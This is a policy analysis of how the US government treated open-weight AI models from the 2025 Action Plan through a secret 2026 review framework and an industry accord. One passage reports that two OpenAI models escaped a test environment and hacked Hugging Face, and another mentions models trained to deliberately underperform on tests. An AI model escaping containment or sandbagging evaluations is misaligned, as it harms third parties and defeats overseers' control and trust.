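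### The August framework

On 3 August, White House officials confirmed that they had finished the voluntary framework. They presented it the next day to staff from more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but did not publish it. Most public information about the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings.

According to the fullest account, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The June order did not limit coverage to closed models. A person familiar with the briefing told Fortune (2026) that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

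A developer that takes part submits the model for up to 30 days, in a version as close as possible to the one it plans to launch. During the review, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the government carry out the review. 高 reports that the National Cyber Director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries led the work jointly. The NSA has a key role, and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in late August, in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, that its deputy director wanted access to "all" models. The NSA can download an open model only once it is public, when attackers can download it too.

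The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. That is reasonable, since restrictions after release would achieve little, but it is not a reason to skip testing before release.

*Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by American companies. Chinese models are outside the system because their developers have little reason to volunteer. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen" (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). The administration has considered using the Entity List, a trade blacklist, to cut off American access to Chinese models without a licence. It has also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies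 guarantee the models' security and accept liability for breaches.

Even without the exemption, the phrase "state-of-the-art" could leave out dangerous open models. If it means "as good as the best current model", an open model that trails the best closed ones by six months would never qualify, however dangerous it was. A threshold fixed at a certain level of hacking ability, which the June order seems to call for, would cover such a model once it reached that level.

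### Why the framework exempts open models

Most of the explanations for the exemption have come from outside observers, not officials. TechCentral.ie wrote that it was probably meant to help the United States compete with China, and Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* described it as a possible sign that the administration wanted more American open models. Delay matters in this competition, since Moonshot promised to release Kimi K3's weights within 11 days of launching the model. A developer in a hurry could decline a voluntary review, but if Ji is right about the pressure to take part, the exemption spares developers of open models a real burden.

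Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought the administration was "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly" than of Chinese competition. That concern fits the plan's argument that startups should not have to depend on a closed supplier. A review that applied to everyone could favour large companies, which have the staff to deal with the NSA and the money to postpone a launch.

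A third explanation is that open models were less capable. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, noted in August that open models did not yet match the top American models. This does not justify an exemption, because a capability threshold would leave out weaker models anyway. The exemption affects only open models that cross the threshold.

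Recent events had also drawn attention to closed models. Days before the meeting, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. According to a Hugging Face analysis cited in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026), the models carried out 17,600 hacking actions in five days. The incident was a good reason to start with closed models, but not to leave out open ones.

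Lobbying may have contributed too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries the week before the meeting, soon after Nvidia signed the July letter defending open weights. Mitchell does not report what they discussed.

The main objection to the exemption is that open models are hard to recall, a difficulty that PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) points out. Testing before release and giving hospitals a month's head start are therefore both worth more for an open model than for a closed one. Under the exemption, officials review only the releases that a company could still reverse.

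Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, objected that a voluntary framework for closed models alone "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, while the country still had no predictable process set out in law. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden adviser, told Axios that the treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. If reviews delay closed American models, some customers may turn to open ones, and the best of those are Chinese. The effect is probably small, because a month's delay is short compared with the closed models' lead.

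The exemption has probably done little harm so far, because American open models still trail the closed ones that officials test. It would do much more harm if an American company published the weights of a model at or near the frontier.

### The report of a reversal

The administration may already have changed its mind. On 13 August, PYMNTS relayed a report by WIRED that the White House was preparing to bring open models into the framework once they reached "frontier-level capabilities". The report is credible about what officials intended, since people familiar with the 4 August meeting had told Mitchell that the idea was under consideration. But it did not show that the framework's text had changed, and a rule limited to frontier models could still miss a dangerous open model a few months behind them.

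CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had yet to release the framework, so outsiders could not check its contents. By then more than 25 organisations from the political left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, had written to ask for its publication. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the previews. Nvidia and Meta, which publish open models, attended the August meeting, but a small laboratory or university group might not have known whether the exemption still applied to it.

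Officials defended the secrecy by citing national security and saying the document was still evolving. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw none for hiding how the programme worked. His distinction is sensible because publishing the test questions could help a developer train a model to pass or deliberately underperform, while disclosing whether open models are covered would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

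### The September order and the industry accord

The order Trump signed on 29 September concerned terminology, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). It introduced "super intelligence" as the official term.

The accord that Trump signed with technology executives the same day has more substance. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and names six companies that joined: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They promised to adopt internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an independent auditor check whether the controls work. A committee of each company's board would review the findings.

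The accord has no announced means of enforcement, although Trump called it "morally binding". It acknowledges that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time", the Associated Press reported (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

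Neither Duball nor Rugaber and colleagues mention a provision on open weights. The promises could still matter for open models, because Meta and Nvidia publish such models and an auditor could ask to see test results before the weights go online. But controls that monitor a model in use would not cover downloaded copies. Duball's list of companies does not include Amazon, which makes the best American open model, or Ai2.

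News searches covering October to early December found no announcement that the government had ended or confirmed the exemption. The public debate had shifted to Chinese models. It included the House chairs' report in November and, as Dille reported on 2 December, the Business Software Alliance's appeal to lawmakers to preserve access to open weights.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose an American company trains a model with 300 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens and plans to publish the weights in two months. Training takes about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above the threshold in Biden's order. In the company's own tests, the model completes the 32-step attack on a simulated network in six of ten attempts, about as often as the best closed models that British and American evaluators tested in July 2026. The table shows how federal rules would treat the model at four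 different times.

| Rules | Would they cover the model? | What the company must do before publishing | What it may choose to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, until January 2025 | Yes, because of its training compute | Report its training plans, the ownership and protection of the weights, and its red-team results | Nothing further |
| The Action Plan, July 2025 | No binding rules | Nothing | Ask CAISI to test the model |
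| The framework as reported in early August 2026 | No, because the model is open | Nothing | Ask CAISI to test the model |
| The position in December 2026 | Unclear | Nothing, though a company that signed the accord has promised controls and an audit | Ask the government whether the model is covered and offer it early access |

The company could publish the model on the planned day in all four cases. Biden's order would have given the Commerce Department a record that the model was good at hacking, which officials could have used to warn hospitals or banks.

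The duty to report also depended heavily on the model's design. Many recent models use only some of their parameters at a time. If the company's model used only 60 billion at a time, training would take about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, which is below Biden's interim threshold. The company would then have had nothing to report, even if the model was just as good at hacking. The NSA's benchmark would treat the two versions alike, which is a clear improvement, provided officials apply it to open models at all.

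The August rules are harder to apply if a company first offers a model as a paid service and posts the weights two weeks later, much as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. On launch day, officials could ask for a review because nobody outside the company had the weights yet, or they could exempt the model because the company had announced that it would publish them. It is unclear from the reported definition which they should do. The review would be most useful if it applied regardless of the company's plans for the weights.

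In December, the company would be prudent to contact the National Cyber Director's office well before publication. If officials accepted the model, the company could give them a month with it, host it for trusted partners for the second month and still publish on time. If they declined because the weights were going to be open, the company could go to CAISI or pay for an outside test. State law might require more, since California and New York are among the states that have acted on AI safety.

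### Whether the administration departed from the plan

Scientific American called the June order a major shift, while the White House presented it as a continuation. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the Action Plan among the steps that led up to the order. For open models, the White House's description is more convincing. The plan had called for evaluating frontier models in partnership with developers, and the order added a timetable, a threshold and a decision-maker while keeping participation voluntary.

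The change was much larger for closed models. In June 2026, officials chose a model's first customers and forced a company to take a model offline, neither of which the plan had suggested they would do. They also moved the lead on cyber testing from a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency that works in secret. Companies that kept their weights closed had good reason to feel misled if they had read the plan as a promise to leave releases to developers.

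The August exemption follows the plan's language on developer choice more closely than the June order does, but it goes further than that language requires. The plan left release decisions to developers and did not ask officials to avoid testing open models beforehand. Including open models in testing, as WIRED reported the White House was preparing to do, would therefore have been consistent with the plan as long as the tests stayed voluntary.

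It would also have left most of NTIA's 2024 procedure unimplemented. The June order provides one indicator, hacking ability, and one threshold, but crossing the threshold leads only to an offer of early access. No published rule sets a test result that should delay the release of weights, so a company whose model did alarmingly well at hacking could accept the NSA's help and still publish the weights the next day.

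## How the text compares with what advocates had asked for

The White House received 10,068 public comments on the plan. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, sorted their recommendations into 20 topics. The Open Source Initiative reported that the open-source topic contained 156 recommendations from 123 organisations. Eight requests are specific enough to compare with the plan's text. The plan meets one, partly meets three and leaves out four.

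### What supporters of open models wanted

Nearly all the advocates wanted the government to stay out of release decisions. Ai2 (2025) asked it to avoid "burdensome requirements on open-source AI". IBM (2025) wanted rules on risky uses of AI, whether the model was open or closed. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) made a similar argument for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, adding that reporting rules hurt startups most, since some have no lawyer on staff. Meta also urged the government not to restrict open models, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*.

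Almost as many advocates asked for public computing. Hugging Face (2025) wanted the government to expand NAIRR and reserve part of all publicly funded computing for open-source projects. The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies and research institutions that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, asked the White House to help pass the CREATE AI Act and make NAIRR permanent. Andreessen Horowitz proposed a new National AI Competitiveness Institute to give startups and researchers computing, data and evaluation tools. The Institute for Progress (2025) wanted NAIRR to run American open models for free, so people could try them without renting chips. This would mainly help small developers, whose models may have too few users to justify a server.

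Ai2 asked for money for a "truly open ecosystem" in which several kinds of institution would share models, data and code. IFP proposed prizes for American open models.

Hugging Face made the most detailed case for open datasets. It wrote that publishers were selling data licences to closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and that good data could now cost as much as the computing for a frontier model. It recommended public investment in open datasets and tax incentives for organisations that contribute data. Andreessen Horowitz's *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure* (Perault, 2025) suggested an "AI-Ready Data Initiative" tied to federally funded research.

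Meta wanted federal agencies to use open models wherever possible, and the AI Alliance wanted purchasing guidelines to favour them. IFP's database lists Mozilla as requesting more government use of open-source AI. In its own summary, Mozilla complained that too much AI development "stays behind closed doors".

Google, whose best models are closed, made the plainest request for protection from liability. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* quotes it as writing that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". Publishers of open models have even more reason to want this protection, since they cannot cut off users.

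IBM, Meta and the AI Alliance opposed export controls on open models. IBM accepted controls on hardware, such as a cap on how many GPUs a target country could run together in one data centre. Meta argued that controls on open models would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard.

The Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the White House rely on the Initiative's own Open Source AI Definition.

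| Request | Nearest words or provision in the plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No licence or restriction on release | Release is "fundamentally up to the developer" | Met |
| Public compute | A "lean and sustainable" operations capability for NAIRR | Partly met |
| Money for fully open models | "Ensure America has leading open models", without funding | Absent |
| Open datasets | More private-sector data through NAIRR, and disclosure of some research datasets | Partly met |
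| Preference in federal purchasing | "Ample flexibility to customize models", open or closed | Absent |
| Protection from liability for others' misuse | Review of FTC cases that "unduly burden AI innovation" | Absent |
| No export controls on weights | New controls on chipmaking parts; no mention of weights | Partly met |
| A clear definition of openness | "Open-source and open-weight", with neither term defined | Absent |

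Some of these verdicts are debatable. The plan meets the first request only as a statement of policy, because it is not binding. It supports NAIRR but reserves none of NAIRR's computing power for open models. The data that companies share through NAIRR is useful to the approved researchers who can access it, but it is not open. The FTC review could spare companies some federal cases, but it would not stop a hospital from suing a developer over a modified model. The plan proposes no new export controls on model weights, but it does not rule them out.

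Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz also wanted the administration to confirm that developers may train models on copyrighted material. The plan does not mention copyright. The question is particularly awkward for developers of fully open models, because publishing their training data shows copyright holders exactly what they trained on.

### Money for fully open models

The most important gap is funding. The plan adopts Ai2's goal of strong American open models but includes none of the money Ai2 considered necessary to reach it. One possible defence is that the plan lists only steps agencies could take with their existing powers and budgets.

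But IFP's prizes would have fitted within that limit. The America COMPETES Act of 2010 already lets the heads of federal agencies offer cash prizes for meeting a set goal. An agency could have found a few million dollars in its existing budget and offered the money only to American teams, on condition that the winner published the model. IFP suggested prizes for scientific models and for general models that are reliable, hard to misuse and demonstrably free of back doors. (A back door is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently.)

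Prizes have limits too. IFP acknowledged that nobody has a reliable way to detect back doors, so that prize would first require a research breakthrough. Prizes also pay only after the work is done, and most university labs, unlike companies, can't afford to hire engineers and rent chips in the hope of winning. Prizes could therefore have supplemented, but not replaced, the kind of grants that Ai2 wanted and later received from the National Science Foundation.

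IFP also doubted an assumption behind the plan, writing that most users can very easily switch from one open model to another and that public goods such as open datasets help foreign developers as well as American ones. It therefore wanted the government to make American models more reliable, so that banks, utilities and governments would choose them first. These customers evaluate products at length and are slow to change suppliers. IFP was right to warn that users switch easily. Meta's models had about twice as many monthly downloads as DeepSeek's when it wrote, and Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads four months later.

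The Open Forum for Artificial Intelligence (2025), the university-led group that includes the Open Source Initiative, made the most detailed request for federal investment in open-source AI, but for a different document, the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan. It submitted the request on 29 May 2025, and OSTP had apparently still not published the plan by December 2026. The group asked for steady funding for a network of universities building AI tools, and for investment in open-source models for health care, education, agriculture and research. It also named three projects that turn library, university and government collections into open datasets.

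The Open Forum makes a good argument for public money. A company has little reason to pay for a dataset that its competitors can use for free, so too few such datasets exist. The dollar figures in the other submissions are less convincing. Hugging Face cited a "2000x multiplier", meaning that $4 billion invested in open systems could create $8 trillion in value. IFP and the Open Source Initiative gave similar totals for open-source software. The Open Source Initiative explained more carefully that its figure is roughly what companies would have to spend to build the software if it did not exist. That figure does not measure the return on the next dollar the government spends, and it covers ordinary software, which is much cheaper to run than a large model.

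### Purchasing and the definition

A federal purchasing preference for open models would have given developers customers, which most American open models lacked. It would have needed little new money, since agencies were going to buy AI anyway. The AI Alliance asked the administration to tell agencies not to prefer proprietary models and to set guidelines to "prioritize open models" whenever feasible. The plan's procurement toolbox is supposed to let any agency choose among several models, which roughly satisfies the request for equal treatment, but the plan doesn't give open models priority.

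Advocates disagreed about how to define open-source AI. The Open Source Initiative wanted the government to help the industry agree on a definition, and offered its own from October 2024. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must publish the weights, the full training code and either the original training data or, where sharing it would be illegal, enough detail for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system".

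The AI Alliance told the White House that a formal definition would be premature. Its submission uses "open" for any model whose weights are public under a permissive licence for research and commercial use. DeepSeek's R1 meets that definition but not the Open Source Initiative's, because the company did not document its training data. The choice of definition also affects Meta, which co-founded the Alliance: Platformer notes that the Open Source Initiative does not accept Llama as open source because of the restrictions Meta places on it.

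The plan used both "open-source" and "open-weight" without defining either or taking a side, which mainly helped publishers of open-weight models. The omission did little harm to the Open Source Initiative in 2025 because the plan offered no money that depended on the definition. A definition would matter much more if Congress created grants or a purchasing preference for open models, because developers with secret training data would have a strong reason to claim those benefits.

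### Similar wording and actual influence

The plan's reasons for supporting open models closely resemble those in the submissions. Hugging Face wrote that such models give companies "independence from single providers", and the plan says they free startups from dependence on a closed provider. IFP mentioned that developers can adapt an open model without showing confidential data to the company that made it. IBM argued that the more people build on American open models, the more technological power stays within America's sphere of influence. The plan makes this point more briefly when it refers to the models' "geostrategic value".

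These similarities are weak evidence that the submissions influenced the plan, because the arguments were already common. Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, had argued for open models in print four months before the comment deadline. An unusual proposal that appeared in one submission and then in the plan would be better evidence. The most unusual proposal in the open-models section is the financial market for compute, but Hugging Face, the AI Alliance and the Open Source Initiative did not ask for one. In Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of Ai2's comment, called the recommendation on small businesses "more unexpected".

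The plan matches the requests most closely on the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). But the NAIRR pilot was already running and had support from both parties, so the plan's drafters would have known about it without hearing from Hugging Face or IBM.

Advocates may have had more influence in person. Lambert mentions "some private discussions with White House staff" about the state of AI, but doesn't say when they took place or whether they changed anything. The submissions probably helped by showing that a wide range of companies would welcome a passage favorable to open models, but there is no good evidence that any one of them led to a particular sentence.

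### What supporters of safeguards received

People who worried about dangerous models asked mainly for government testing, and they got much of it. Anthropic told the White House that R1 had answered most of the company's questions about biological weapons, even clearly malicious ones. According to Platformer, Anthropic wanted the government to be able to quickly evaluate any model, foreign or domestic, "released onto the open internet". The plan assigns CAISI to evaluate frontier models for such risks and to study Chinese ones. It sets no timeline for this work, and developers can decline to take part.

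IFP in effect asked for a capability ceiling on open models, which the plan does not include. It wrote that models with "highly offense-favored capabilities" in areas such as hacking and biotechnology would need to be kept from adversaries. For all other models, it wanted a thriving open-source ecosystem. IFP put this exception at the start of a section on helping American open models, which is evidence that an advocate can support both open models and a ceiling.

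Other groups made broader requests. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted powerful systems to be reliable and "stay under human control" (ARI (2025)). The plan recommends research on control and robustness, which may help, but requires nothing of developers. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for denying advantages to adversaries. The plan's stricter enforcement of chip controls serves that goal, but its support for leading open models could undermine it, because adversaries can download those models too.

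| Request | What the plan offers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Government capacity to test models quickly | Voluntary evaluations led by CAISI | Partly met |
| Keeping the most dangerous models from adversaries | Security advice for developers, but no limit on releasing weights | Partly met for closed models, absent for open ones |
| Reliable systems under human control | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | Partly met |

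The large companies had put little pressure on the administration to go further. Platformer found the word "safety" only once in the submissions from OpenAI and Google and not at all in Meta's. Anthropic used it only when referring to the AI Safety Institute, the body that became CAISI, and presented its concerns as national security issues. Vice President JD Vance had said in February that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", which gave companies good reason to choose their words carefully. Their submissions are therefore better evidence of what they thought the administration would accept than of how worried they were.

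### Reactions in July 2025

Supporters of open models welcomed the plan. Lambert thought it made very clear that the US should invest more in them, and "for the right reasons". The policy analyst Daniel Castro told FedScoop that the administration had made the "right call", arguing that open models lower barriers for American developers and spread American tools abroad. Partnership on AI's *Understanding the US AI Action Plan* reports that IBM's chief executive praised the priority given to open innovation and that Meta welcomed the support for investment.

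Lambert's main complaint, which fell outside the open-models section, was that the plan should have addressed immigration, because many researchers could not get visas in time to attend conferences in the United States. He also took the plan's milder recommendation, to study Chinese models for propaganda, as a sign that the government was unlikely to ban Qwen or DeepSeek soon, which he considered good news for now.

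The Open Source Initiative listed other recommendations for its members to watch, including one on keeping software from foreign adversaries out of American AI data centres. If officials applied it strictly, this could become a problem for open-source projects, because volunteers from many countries, including China, contribute to the same code.

Andreessen Horowitz's reaction was the most generous. The summary of *The State of American AI Policy* (Casado, Midha and Torenberg, 2025), a discussion the firm published in August, says the plan puts scientific progress and open source "at the center". That is an exaggeration, since open models take up only a small part of the plan.

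Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and civil society groups, gave a more mixed response. It welcomed the aim of leading open models and the support for NAIRR, but wanted more work on how to adopt open models safely, including how to divide responsibility among everyone involved, from the original developer to the company that puts the model into a product. It also saw a need for independent checks on privately developed systems. Its concern about responsibility relates to the same gap as Google's request for protection from liability, although the two organizations would probably fill it differently.

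More than 100 civil society and academic groups rejected the plan's overall direction and signed a rival "People's AI Action Plan", which puts public well-being, shared prosperity and security first. This broad objection gives little indication of their views on open models.

### The July 2026 letter

On 24 July 2026, a year after the plan, companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, defending the one request that the plan had clearly met. Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 eight days earlier, and the federal government was still preparing its testing framework.

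The list of signatories grew quickly, so accounts of it differ. Constantin counted 25 on the first day, without OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), published the next day, gave 32, including OpenAI. The copy on Microsoft's website, still dated 24 July, has about 270 names, including Google, Amazon and the Linux Foundation but not Anthropic. It must be a later version, since EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026) cites Microsoft as saying that the total passed 270 by 3 August.

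The letter asks for more computing power for startups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. All three requests would have fit into the 2025 submissions. Advocates evidently thought the plan had not settled the question of restrictions and had not gone far enough on computing and data.

In a new request, the signatories also asked policymakers to distinguish ordinary distillation (training one model on another's outputs) from unlawful attempts to copy closed models. A broad ban on distillation could harm American developers of open models, who also use the technique and often cannot afford to produce all their training data in other ways.

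The letter does not repeat the requests for a purchasing preference, protection from liability or a definition of openness. It is almost entirely about open weights, and it calls for shared datasets but not for developers to publish their own training data. Lambert's Interconnects is among the roughly 270 signatories, but Ai2 and the Open Source Initiative are not. Both had asked in 2025 for fuller openness, which the letter would not have advanced, though they may have had other reasons for not signing. The Open Source Initiative endorsed a separate call for more open models that September.

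The 2026 letter is more candid about risk than the earlier submissions, acknowledging that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". In 2025 the Open Source Initiative wrote that researchers had found no evidence that open-weight models were more vulnerable to misuse than closed software. IBM cited NTIA's 2024 conclusion that the government should not restrict open weights, but left out the monitoring that NTIA had proposed alongside it.

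The signatories answer that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither shows that every model should be open as soon as it is ready. Defenders could get access before the public, for example. The signatories also want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard works badly for published weights because nobody can recall them, whereas the operator of a closed service can correct it after the first incident. The word "premature" implies that some restriction might one day be timely, but the signatories do not say what evidence would justify it.

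### Access to other people's models

Three days after the letter, more than 30 companies announced the Open Secure AI Alliance. Kelley (2026), in *More than 30 companies form open-source AI alliance*, wrote that it aimed to build industry support for continued access to and work with open-source models. An alliance can keep up pressure longer than a letter can, and this one combined access with security when the main argument against open models was their hacking abilities.

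The Business Software Alliance stressed customers' freedom to choose. Its chief executive, Espinel (2026), wrote in August that its members build with both open and closed models and that the government should not favour either. She also asked for public investment in shared defences, including red-teaming tools and reference datasets. On 2 December the group appealed to lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, as Dille reported. The appeal came 12 days after the House chairs' report on Chinese models.

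By then the argument had moved from the freedom to publish models to the freedom to use them. For many companies, using the most capable open-weight models meant using Chinese ones. The plan leaves release decisions to developers, but it does not promise that businesses may use any open model they like, and its goal is for the leading models to be American. Congress could ban Chinese models from every federal contract without reducing the freedom to publish weights that the plan intended for American developers.

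Advocates also still wanted legal protection. In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed a "safe harbor" for open weights, which usually means a rule that shields people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Unlike most of what advocates had received by then, such a rule would need an act of Congress to reliably protect developers from private lawsuits.
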